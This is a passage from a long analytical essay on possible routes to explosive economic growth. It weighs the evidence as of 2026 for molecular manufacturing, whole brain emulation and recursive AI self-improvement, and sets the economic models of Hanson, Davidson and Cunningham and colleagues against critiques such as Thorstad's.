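Drexler had designed for some of this by making his arms short and thick, so that heat would bend them less, and by putting the construction work in a vacuum. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also explains why cells might use soft materials even if hard ones would work better. Only weak forces hold a folded protein in shape, so a random mutation often produces a slightly different protein that still works. Evolution would have far fewer small changes to work with if the materials were tightly bonded. Engineers don't have that limitation and can make things from hard materials such as steel. This is a good reason not to treat the absence of diamond gears in nature as evidence against them. But it also means that living cells prove only that soft machines work, so the case for hard ones has to rest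 on calculation and experiment.

The two sides are closer on where to begin. In his 2003 letters, Drexler suggested starting with molecular machines that work in solution and using those to build machines with more control. Jones wrote in an earlier article, *The future of nanotechnology*, that radical nanotechnology could still bring great benefits and that the question was how best to achieve it.

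Soft machines would not necessarily be slow. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and they can double in less than a day. They could already support a growth mode faster than Hanson's if copying speed were the only limit. But farmers have relied on self-copying molecular machinery for ten thousand years, and it has never made the economy double within a year. Crops need land, water and sunlight, and they supply only some of the things people want. Enzymes can make a few hard materials, including bone and the lignin in wood, but an economy also needs wires and chips.

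### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

The best evidence that dry, precise chemistry can work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose research team includes Freitas and Merkle. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp needle over a flat surface. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reversed this arrangement by moving a flat silicon chip above a surface dotted with tall molecules. Each molecule serves both as the needle that images the chip and as a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms, capped with iodine.

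The team first uses voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two reactive spots. It then knocks the iodine off a tool and lines the tool up with the spots. With the voltage off, it repeatedly brings the tool and chip together and pulls them apart, going 50 picometres deeper each time, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair. After each try, it takes an image to see whether the carbon has moved to the chip. Mechanical motion drives the reaction, which needs no enzyme or water.

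Placing a single pair worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. Harder steps, such as attaching a second pair to the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms, worked 84 to 92 percent of the time. The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, 18 atoms in all.

In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon without preparing the spots first. It delivered its carbon only 54 percent of the time and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The team then made a new tool with slightly shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom that had held the load. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. The team could remove about ten atoms in sequence with it, whereas the first tool had limited them to about five steps.

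These results count against Smalley's doubt that anyone could do such chemistry with "only dry surfaces and a vacuum", and support Drexler's reply that one can change the conditions if a reaction goes wrong. Smalley's other prediction has held up better so far, because the list of reliable reactions is still very short. The two papers cover adding carbon pairs to silicon, lengthening the resulting chains and removing silicon atoms. The same group had earlier shown how to remove hydrogen.

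CBN is still very far from a self-copying machine. Drexler's minimal assembler has about a million times as many atoms as the X. It tolerates one error in 100 million operations, while CBN's most reliable carbon-placing step fails about once in 37. At a success rate of 93 percent per step, all nine steps of the X would succeed on the first try only about half the time, and a hundred steps would do so about once in 900 tries. Cowie and colleagues work at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and chemists make the tools by conventional methods. The apparatus is also far larger than anything it builds, but advocates expected that. Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* predicted that the first assembler would almost certainly be a large device, perhaps a modified scanning-probe microscope. CBN's apparatus cannot yet make any of its own parts, which matters more for growth than its size.

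AI may take over some of the slow work of positioning. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that manipulates individual molecules to make materials with atomic precision, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Faster positioning would help, but a single instrument, which would now need about a billion years to make a gram, would still be too slow.

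Biological materials avoid that problem because trillions of molecules can assemble themselves at once. In DNA origami, researchers design strands of DNA that fold into a chosen shape. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that the field has progressed from fixed shapes to structures that move and structures that combine DNA with other materials. Their use is still limited because they are not very stable and are hard to manufacture at scale. A general-purpose factory would also need DNA machines that make their own parts, including the DNA, but today's structures depend on strands supplied from outside.

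Proteins are a more capable material, and AI has made them much easier to design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) announced that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (about 11 percent) bound their targets, including at least one for each target. These details come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), which notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported 19 percent. In a second test, the models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of 182 new sequences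 still bound.

An 11 percent success rate is more useful here than it would be for CBN, because a laboratory can test hundreds of designs, keep the ones that work and use cells to produce them in any quantity. But binding only means that a protein attaches to its target. A factory would also need proteins that move parts into position, drive reactions in a set order and respond to instructions, and together they would have to make every component of the factory. Ribosomes already do much of this inside cells, and engineers still take them from cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that an automated laboratory built with Ginkgo Bioworks cut the cost of producing protein by 40 percent, but people still had to build the laboratory and supply its equipment.

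Even sympathetic writers don't claim that a nanofactory is close. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), an enthusiastic review of progress since Drexler's book, calls it a long-term goal. The fastest recent progress, in protein design, has come from AI, and *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* predicts that AI smarter than people will do most of the remaining work too. If that is right, something else would probably start the new growth mode, and molecular nanotechnology would arrive as the last stage of an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves.

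## The case for brain emulation

A lunar factory or a nanofactory could make equipment very quickly, but skilled people would still have to operate it. Brain emulation would let factories produce the workers too. Researchers would scan a preserved brain, write equations for how each type of cell behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer.

Brain emulation appealed to people who expected AI to be hard, because it doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence first. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford University, gives the example of rhythms that keep different parts of the brain in step. Even if thought depends on these rhythms, a correct model of the cells would produce them without anyone knowing what they were for.

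### Training one worker and copying a million

Hanson worked out the economics in 1994 using the example of an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether she has copies. Each copy can take out a loan to buy a body and a computer to run on. If a lawyer's wages would cover the repayments and leave enough for a life worth living, she agrees to be copied. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, so the number of lawyers keeps rising until wages fall to the lowest level that some emulated lawyer will accept. By then a large share of all contract lawyers could be copies of one person.

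Copying also changes what training costs. If training one em costs F and running each copy costs r, then N trained copies cost

F/N + r

each. With a million copies, even a very expensive education adds almost nothing to the price of a worker.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) expands this into a book about an em society. He expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities once employers can choose among about a thousand scanned people. Short-lived copies called spurs would do most of the work, often spending about an hour on a task before they end or retire. Hanson's talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012) describes a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day, because each morning a thousand copies of him each do a two-hour job and only one goes on to enjoy the afternoon.

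Ems could also think faster than people. Hanson told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that a typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed. But he does not expect this to raise growth much, because he assumes that an em's cost is proportional to its speed. One em at 1,000 times human speed would then do about as much thinking as 1,000 ems at human speed, for the same money. In his account, growth rises mainly because labour can be accumulated.

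### An economy that doubles every few weeks

Hanson estimates that an em economy would double every few weeks. He bases this on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in output, and on the historical trend in growth rates. Only the factory times are evidence about ems in particular, and they are a rough guide at best, because a machine shop can produce its own weight in parts without producing everything needed for another machine shop.

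Hanson's 1998 formula for machines that do human jobs also applies to brain emulations, but it gives a doubling time of 18 months, about 26 times as long as three weeks.

Hanson argues that ems could plan and invest in an economy that doubles in three weeks because they would run so fast. To an em running at 1,000 times human speed, three weeks would feel like 58 years, so the economy would seem to grow more slowly than ours does. He expects the em era to last only a year or two, which such an em would experience as one or two thousand years.

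### The 2008 roadmap

The book assumes that ems exist and are cheap. Sandberg and Bostrom had asked what it would take to make one, drawing on a 2007 Oxford workshop of neuroscientists, computer scientists and other specialists. They divided the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model of the brain's neurons, and running that model on a large enough computer.

All three depend on how much detail the model needs. An emulator for an old computer can copy what happens to each bit and ignore the electrons, because small differences in the electrons don't affect the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Turbulent fluids lack it. Tiny swirls affect large ones, so a model that leaves out the tiny ones becomes inaccurate. If the brain has no scale separation above the level of single molecules, emulation is probably infeasible. Most people at the workshop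 thought that one of the three levels below would be enough.

| What the model tracks | Memory for a human brain | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires and the state of each connection | 8,000 terabytes | 10¹⁸ |
| Also the voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 terabytes | 10²² |
| Also the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals | 1,000,000 terabytes | 10²⁵ |

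The workshop's favoured levels thus differ by a factor of ten million in computing power.

They also differ in what a scanner has to record. The workshop participants wanted images for all of them that resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. The lower rows also require chemical information, which electron microscopes mostly miss.

### From flies to mice

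Scanning has made the clearest progress since then. Researchers cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, image each slice with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from slice to slice to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. The first connectome, for the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron.

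The largest complete connectomes are of adult fruit flies, whose brains have about 140,000 neurons. Mapping one fly brain took hundreds of scientists six years, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, or 0.2 percent of the brain. In a human brain sample of the same size, people have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

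Human proofreading has been the most expensive step in mapping a brain. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and that proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program that cuts proofreading about eightyfold. If it does as well on a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost $90 to $260 million.

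Schons, who led the 2025 report, now thinks a complete mouse connectome could take about five years and 100 million dollars, although later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. He is counting on better software and on expansion microscopy, which soaks tissue in a gel that swells it to as much as twenty times its original size, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections. Researchers can also stain particular proteins in different colours, which supplies some of the missing chemistry. Official plans are slower. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and the McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect the whole brain to take another 10 to 15 years.

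A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron, 10,000 times less than for the zebrafish. In the forty years since the worm connectome, the cost per neuron has fallen by a factor of about 165. Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about a hundred billion dollars at today's prices for microscopes and storage.

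### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

Critics of brain emulation often point out that nobody has emulated *C. elegans*, although it has only about 300 neurons and biologists have had its wiring diagram for forty years. This is partly because the diagram leaves out some of the signals. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what researchers would expect from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the connections.

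The worm is also unusually hard to study. It bends and twists as it crawls, and the best recordings cover about half its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves. Few of its neurons are thought to fire the sharp electrical spikes that most brain models describe. The worm's case therefore shows that wiring alone is insufficient, but it provides little evidence about whether wiring combined with good recordings would work. The best current model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl and some simple responses to its surroundings.

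Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model with the fly's exact wiring and very simple equations for each neuron. When the researchers fed a sugar signal into its taste neurons, activity spread through the network and activated the neurons that control feeding, in a pattern reasonably close to recordings from real flies. This suggests that some circuits can be modeled at the simplest level in the roadmap's table. But most of the virtual brain stayed silent during the test, and the model cannot fly, court a mate or learn, as Schons points out.

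A zebrafish may soon provide a better test of how well a brain's wiring predicts its activity. Researchers have recorded more than 70,000 neurons, most of the brain, in one larval fish while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. For mammals they will have to rely on such predictions, because no known method can record every neuron in a brain that large.

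The biggest gap in knowledge is how the brain learns. Biologists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds. But connections also strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain grows new ones and removes old ones over days and weeks. Nobody knows the rules for these slower changes well enough to model them. They are hard to measure because the microscopes that can show every connection only work on dead tissue, so no one can compare the same brain before and after a week of learning. Even small errors in these rules could matter a lot. Common drugs and lack of sleep alter memory and mood by changing the brain's chemistry slightly, and an emulation with slightly wrong rules might think clearly for a minute and then drift into something like intoxication.

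Hanson's spurs would not avoid this problem, because a copy that works for one hour still has to remember at the end what its client said at the start.

### What an em would cost to run

Computing power is the requirement closest to being met. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain activity. The processors spent much of their time waiting for data from each other. The simulation was far from an emulation because the team inferred the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

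The main limit is now memory rather than arithmetic. Schons estimates that even a fairly simple human model would need 1 to 3 petabytes, or 1 to 3 million gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so one em would need about 12,500 to 37,500 of them. Rounded outwards to allow for uncertainty, that is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, which would cost 20,000 to 80,000 dollars an hour to rent at 2 dollars per chip per hour.

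This estimate already assumes that the simulation updates a connection only when a signal arrives, which could make it 10 to 50 times as fast. A straightforward program updates every connection 10,000 times a second, although a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. An em run that way would need hundreds of thousands of chips or more, because each chip reads and writes its stored data at a limited speed. Long-term learning may also double the memory needed, but the estimate assumes that storing numbers less precisely can offset this.

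Such an em could run at up to about five times human speed. The program advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step, and the neuron calculations take about 11 of those. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short. Hanson's typical em would have a tenth of a microsecond per step, in which light travels 30 metres, so it would need completely different hardware. This barely affects his growth estimate, which doesn't depend on fast minds. But it weakens his answer about planning, since an em at five times human speed would experience a three-week doubling as 15 weeks.

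Running faster makes each hour of thought cheaper, because the em occupies the same memory at any speed. The table compares the cost with a skilled professional who costs an employer 200 dollars an hour. The number of times computing costs must halve before the em is as cheap is

log₂(cost of an hour of thought / hourly wage).

| Hardware cost per hour | Speed | Cost of an hour of thought | Multiple of the wage | Halvings needed |
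|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5 times human | $4,000 | 20 | 4.3 |
| $40,000 | 5 times human | $8,000 | 40 | 5.3 |
| $40,000 | human | $40,000 | 200 | 7.6 |
| $80,000 | human | $80,000 | 400 | 8.6 |

If computing costs halve every two years, as Hanson assumed in 1998, the cost of an em would fall to the professional's wage after roughly 9 to 17 years. Matching a worker who costs 20 dollars an hour would take another 3.3 halvings, or almost seven years. The table also assumes that the em works every hour it runs. Only spurs come close to that, and Hanson estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three compared with ems who need rest and leisure.

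On today's hardware, ems would be far too scarce to affect growth. One forecast puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 H100s per em, the entire stock could run 2,000 ems, which at top speed would do as much thinking as 10,000 people. Ems would also have to compete with AI, which can already write a long memo for a few cents.

The cost of running ems matters far more than the cost of training them. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would lack any one person's memories and skills. Hanson's plan to copy a trained lawyer could still work if such a generic em can learn. Suppose it had to spend twenty years growing up and studying. At five times human speed and 40,000 dollars an hour, this would take four years and cost 1.4 billion dollars. Shared among only 2,000 copies, that is 700,000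 dollars each, less than the cost of running one copy for 18 hours.

### Shortcuts and larger budgets

Better algorithms could bring costs down faster than better chips. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the computing estimates might shrink drastically if someone found shortcuts for updating the model. Hanson assumed in 1994 that a brain model would need 10¹⁵ bits of memory, or 125 terabytes, which would fit on about 1,600 H100s. The current estimate is 8 to 24 times larger. With Hanson's figure, an hour of thought at five times human speed would cost about 625 dollars, and fewer than two more halvings would bring that down to the professional's wage. To make the model that small, programmers would have to find out which of the brain's roughly 170 trillion connections they can merge, compress or leave out.

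They could go further and train an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation. This might work well for a few seconds of behaviour at a time, but it is harder to see how the network would capture the way a person's skills and opinions develop over months, because the original emulation would have to run for months to provide examples. The network also might not count as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve that word for models that reproduce the brain's internal causes as well as its behaviour. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions.

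An emulation could also need a more detailed model of the brain. If the model has to track chemical concentrations, the roadmap's figure of a million terabytes would add eight to ten halvings to those in the table, or 16 to 20 years at Hanson's rate.

More money would help with some of these problems. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and their funding probably amounts to tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with the hundreds of billions that companies spend on AI. Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and the first human one tens of billions, though these figures could well be off by a factor of ten. An industry the size of AI could afford that. Scanning would benefit most, because twice as many microscopes can scan a brain in half the time. If engineers can combine the fastest existing optics with the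 sharpest expansion methods, about 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. Money would do less to help researchers understand the brain, as Sandberg and Bostrom warned, and they understand its rules of learning least.

AGI could design the experiments and trace the neurons, but some of the remaining steps would still happen at the speed of biology and chemistry. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and researchers would need at least two batches to work out the learning rules and check them, so the experiments would take 3 to 12 months. Scanning a mouse brain and testing the resulting emulation would take another two to four months, and scanning a human brain two to four more. The total is 7 to 20 months if no step fails badly, so we should expect the work to take at least about a year. Schons also doubts that AI would speed up the whole process as much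 as it speeds up individual parts, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling delicate tissue.

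## The case for machine intelligence built from scratch

A brain emulation would start with one person's abilities, and engineers would need to understand the brain much better before they could redesign it. AI companies already redesign their models several times a year. They can change a model's structure, training data or training method and keep whatever works, even if nobody can explain why it works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700.

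AI also doesn't need the same mix of abilities as a person. A brain emulation would be roughly as good at everything as the person it was copied from, but AI can be far better than people at one job and useless at another. Employers can therefore start using it long before it matches people overall, though people have to keep doing whatever it does badly.

The biggest difference is that AI can take part in its own development. Brain emulations could also work on improving brain emulation, but for some experiments they would have to wait months for neurons to grow. Most AI research is writing and running code, which AI can do itself.

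### What Good's argument leaves out

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to improve on its own design, since it would be a better designer than the people who built it. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI now openly plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

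But Good's argument doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, which designs one that is 5 percent better, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, just as Good expected, yet none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. An explosion requires each improvement to speed up research enough to make up for the next one being harder to find.

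### When AI research speeds itself up

The modern version of the argument replaces Good's single machine with a workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which builds better AI systems. If researchers halve the computing a model needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Engineers have long used better chips to design better chips, but AI could make this kind of loop much stronger by doing the research itself.

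Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, express this in algebra. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of the same quality needs half as much training compute (the computing power used to train it). Suppose A rises by 1 percent while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay the same.

- AI capability rises by k percent.
- Each 1 percent of extra capability raises the rate of discovery (the amount added to A each year) by r percent.
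- Past discoveries also make new ones easier or harder to find, which changes the rate of discovery by a further s percent.

In total, the rate of discovery rises by s + rk percent. The growth rate of A is the rate of discovery divided by A, and A itself has risen by 1 percent, so growth accelerates only if

s + rk > 1.

If the sum is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, and if it is less than 1, growth slows. In farming, chipmaking and other traditional industries, s is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI adds the term rk to the sum.

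To put numbers on this, the authors rearrange the condition as

R × u × k > 1.

R is the return to research, or the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. A and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so R is about 1. The other two terms use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. A 1 percent rise in A adds about 0.065 points, so k is about 6.5. The last term, u, is the extra research effort companies get from each point, and it has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

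The best available estimate of u is about 9 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that its AI, Claude, made them four times as productive over a period in which Claude gained 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point, compounded, because the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. With this estimate, the product of the three terms is about 0.56, just over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration would require.

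This result could easily be wrong in either direction. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would raise R to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent. Claude would already exceed that. But the engineers probably overestimated how much Claude helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points would make u only 4 percent. Research also depends on experiments, which do not speed up as much as the engineers do. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not strong enough yet, but is getting stronger.

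It could also become strong enough and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. The paper calls such episodes "growth spurts".

More copies of an AI model may also be a poor substitute for a better one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes models that simply add up research effort, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In the paper's own model, efficiency lowers the cost of using AI for tasks it can already do, but only greater capability lets it take over new ones.

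### When output also buys chips

So far the number of chips has stayed fixed, although companies with better AI earn more and can buy more of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add output to the loop. Let y be the percentage rise in output when capability rises by 1 percent. Let t and d be the rise in capability from 1 percent more training compute and 1 percent more data. Finally, let e and i be the rise in the rate of discovery from 1 percent more compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. If spending on chips and data rises in proportion to output, and s is less than 1, growth accelerates when

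rk / (1 − s) + y(t + d) + ky(e + i) / (1 − s) > 1.

The term rk / (1 − s) represents the research loop described earlier. The middle term represents companies spending their income on larger training runs and more data, which can also improve AI without new algorithms. The last term represents companies spending their income on research.

The research loop has an estimated strength of 0.56, so the other terms have to supply the remaining 0.44. The authors assume that training compute raises capability as much as algorithmic efficiency does, so t is also 6.5. By rough arithmetic, if data and research chips contributed nothing, y would have to be about 0.07, so a gain of 16 ECI points would have to triple output.

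"Output" here can mean one company's revenue or world output. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling every year, so the loop might already be strong enough for them, if better models caused most of that growth and the companies can keep buying chips without driving up the price. World output has grown far more slowly. The loop currently depends on AI companies' budgets, and most of that money still comes from investors.

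Chips may matter even if AI becomes very good at writing algorithms. New algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms add nothing until companies have enough compute to use them.

In *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, the research group Forethought puts the chance that better software could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent, compared with 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for making more chips. These figures are judgements, but their order makes sense because a company can build a second chip factory without a new idea, whereas software progress depends on a steady supply of new ideas. Building a factory takes much longer than improving software, so making more chips, the most reliable of the three, is probably also the slowest.

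### From better AI to a larger economy

AI could get better at AI research without getting much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this likely in the near term, because companies can train AI most easily on tasks that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. Software and mathematics could then progress very fast while other fields progress slowly, which would not be a new growth mode.

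Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed models of an economy in which AI can do almost all work, found that automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own. In Hanson's 1998 model, growth also rises without an intelligence explosion, because machines can do people's jobs and keep getting cheaper. The conditions for this economic case are easier to meet than those for Good's, but it also implies that a company can automate its own laboratory completely without starting a new growth mode.

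*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) made the most detailed early economic case. Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output would double in about 2.6 years, almost six times as fast as in the late twentieth century but far slower than Hanson's two-week doubling time. Davidson gave three arguments that AI could cause explosive growth.

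Davidson began with the history of world economic growth, which first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. He explained the acceleration as a loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880 people in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose, which broke the loop, and growth in the leading economies has been steady since. If AI can replace people in both production and research, extra output can pay for more AI instead of more children, and the loop starts again.

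He then turned to the models economists use to explain the steady growth of the last century. In these, each additional machine adds less to output because the number of workers available to operate machines is limited. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, the gains from adding machines no longer shrink, and most of the models predict explosive growth.

Davidson's last argument does not depend on any model. Growth has sped up greatly in the past, and he thought 120 years of steady growth were too few to rule out another acceleration.

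The historical argument depends on output estimates that are mostly guesses based on population. Economists were also much more sceptical. In the survey that Davidson cites, every expert saw at least a 90 percent chance that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century data and didn't ask about AI. Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain. He thought stagnation was plausible too, since slower population growth would eventually mean fewer new researchers.

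Later researchers turned these arguments into simulations. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a loop in which investment buys chips and better algorithms, these let AI do more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output is reinvested. Growth can accelerate in the model, but users choose the most important numbers, including how much compute full automation would take. An imaginary planner makes the investment decisions. In the basic version, the planner knows the future and wants to make people as well off as possible over time. The simulation therefore shows how much would be worth investing if its assumptions were true, which could be far more than real investors would risk.

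Some simplifications in *GATE* probably make its projected growth too fast. For example, the model treats physical and mental tasks alike and ignores shortages of training data. But it also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which has the opposite effect.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds links between fields of research. Progress in one field can help others, and the extra output funds more research in all of them. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, output reaches infinity within six years. Infinite output is impossible, so the result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

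This and the finding that AI's feedback loop is only about half as strong as it needs to be may both be right. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI that companies had at the time, whereas Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen once AI does all the software research.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks arguments of this kind assume far too much growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), he criticizes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become thousands of times more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs exceptionally strong evidence, and that its defenders have offered very little.

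The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers always design proportionately more intelligent machines. As evidence, he compared what Alan Turing designed with what an average person could. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that

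rate of change in intelligence = design effort / difficulty.

If design effort is proportional to the machine's intelligence, I, and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also considered a case in which the difficulty falls in proportion to 1/I. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to I², and in his example it reaches infinity after 18 months. He supported the assumption of falling difficulty with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he thought had taken roughly constant effort. But the research effort needed to keep up that pace rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad is right that this undermines Bostrom's example, because progress was getting harder.

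The same numbers are much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that AI research could speed itself up. An eighteenfold rise in research effort is about four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If five doublings of computing power had also doubled the effective number of chip researchers, progress could have continued without hiring anyone, but chips couldn't do research. Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows fast enough. The return to research seems to be lower in AI software than in chips, at about one doubling per doubling of effort rather than five, and it may fall further.

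Thorstad also raises an objection about how intelligence is measured. Transistor counts have risen 33-million-fold since 1972, but nobody thinks computers have become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains. The ECI follows the same pattern, with each extra point taking about 15 percent more compute. But a linear gain on a test can still be very valuable. If each point raised research effort by 20 percent, the loop would accelerate even if the score rose by only one point at a time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the choice of scale cancels out of the condition.

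Thorstad argues more convincingly that a process can go only as fast as its slowest part allows. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times as fast. Power stations and chip factories also take time to build. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) lists such bottlenecks among the three things that determine how much AI can speed up research.

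These objections are strongest against minds thousands of times more intelligent than ours. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. A new growth mode could begin with AI no more intelligent than people, if it could do their jobs cheaply. But the claim that an economy could double every two weeks is also extraordinary, so his demand for evidence applies equally to it.

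### The evidence in 2026

AI agents already do a large part of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October they completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

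A success rate of 46 percent is useful when a person can catch the failures, but too low for work that nobody checks. An agent attempting five such tasks in a row would complete them all about once in fifty attempts, if the tasks were independent. Researchers also rarely delegated high-level planning to agents, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The doubling since March is good evidence that the research loop is getting stronger, but it doesn't show how much faster AI itself is improving.

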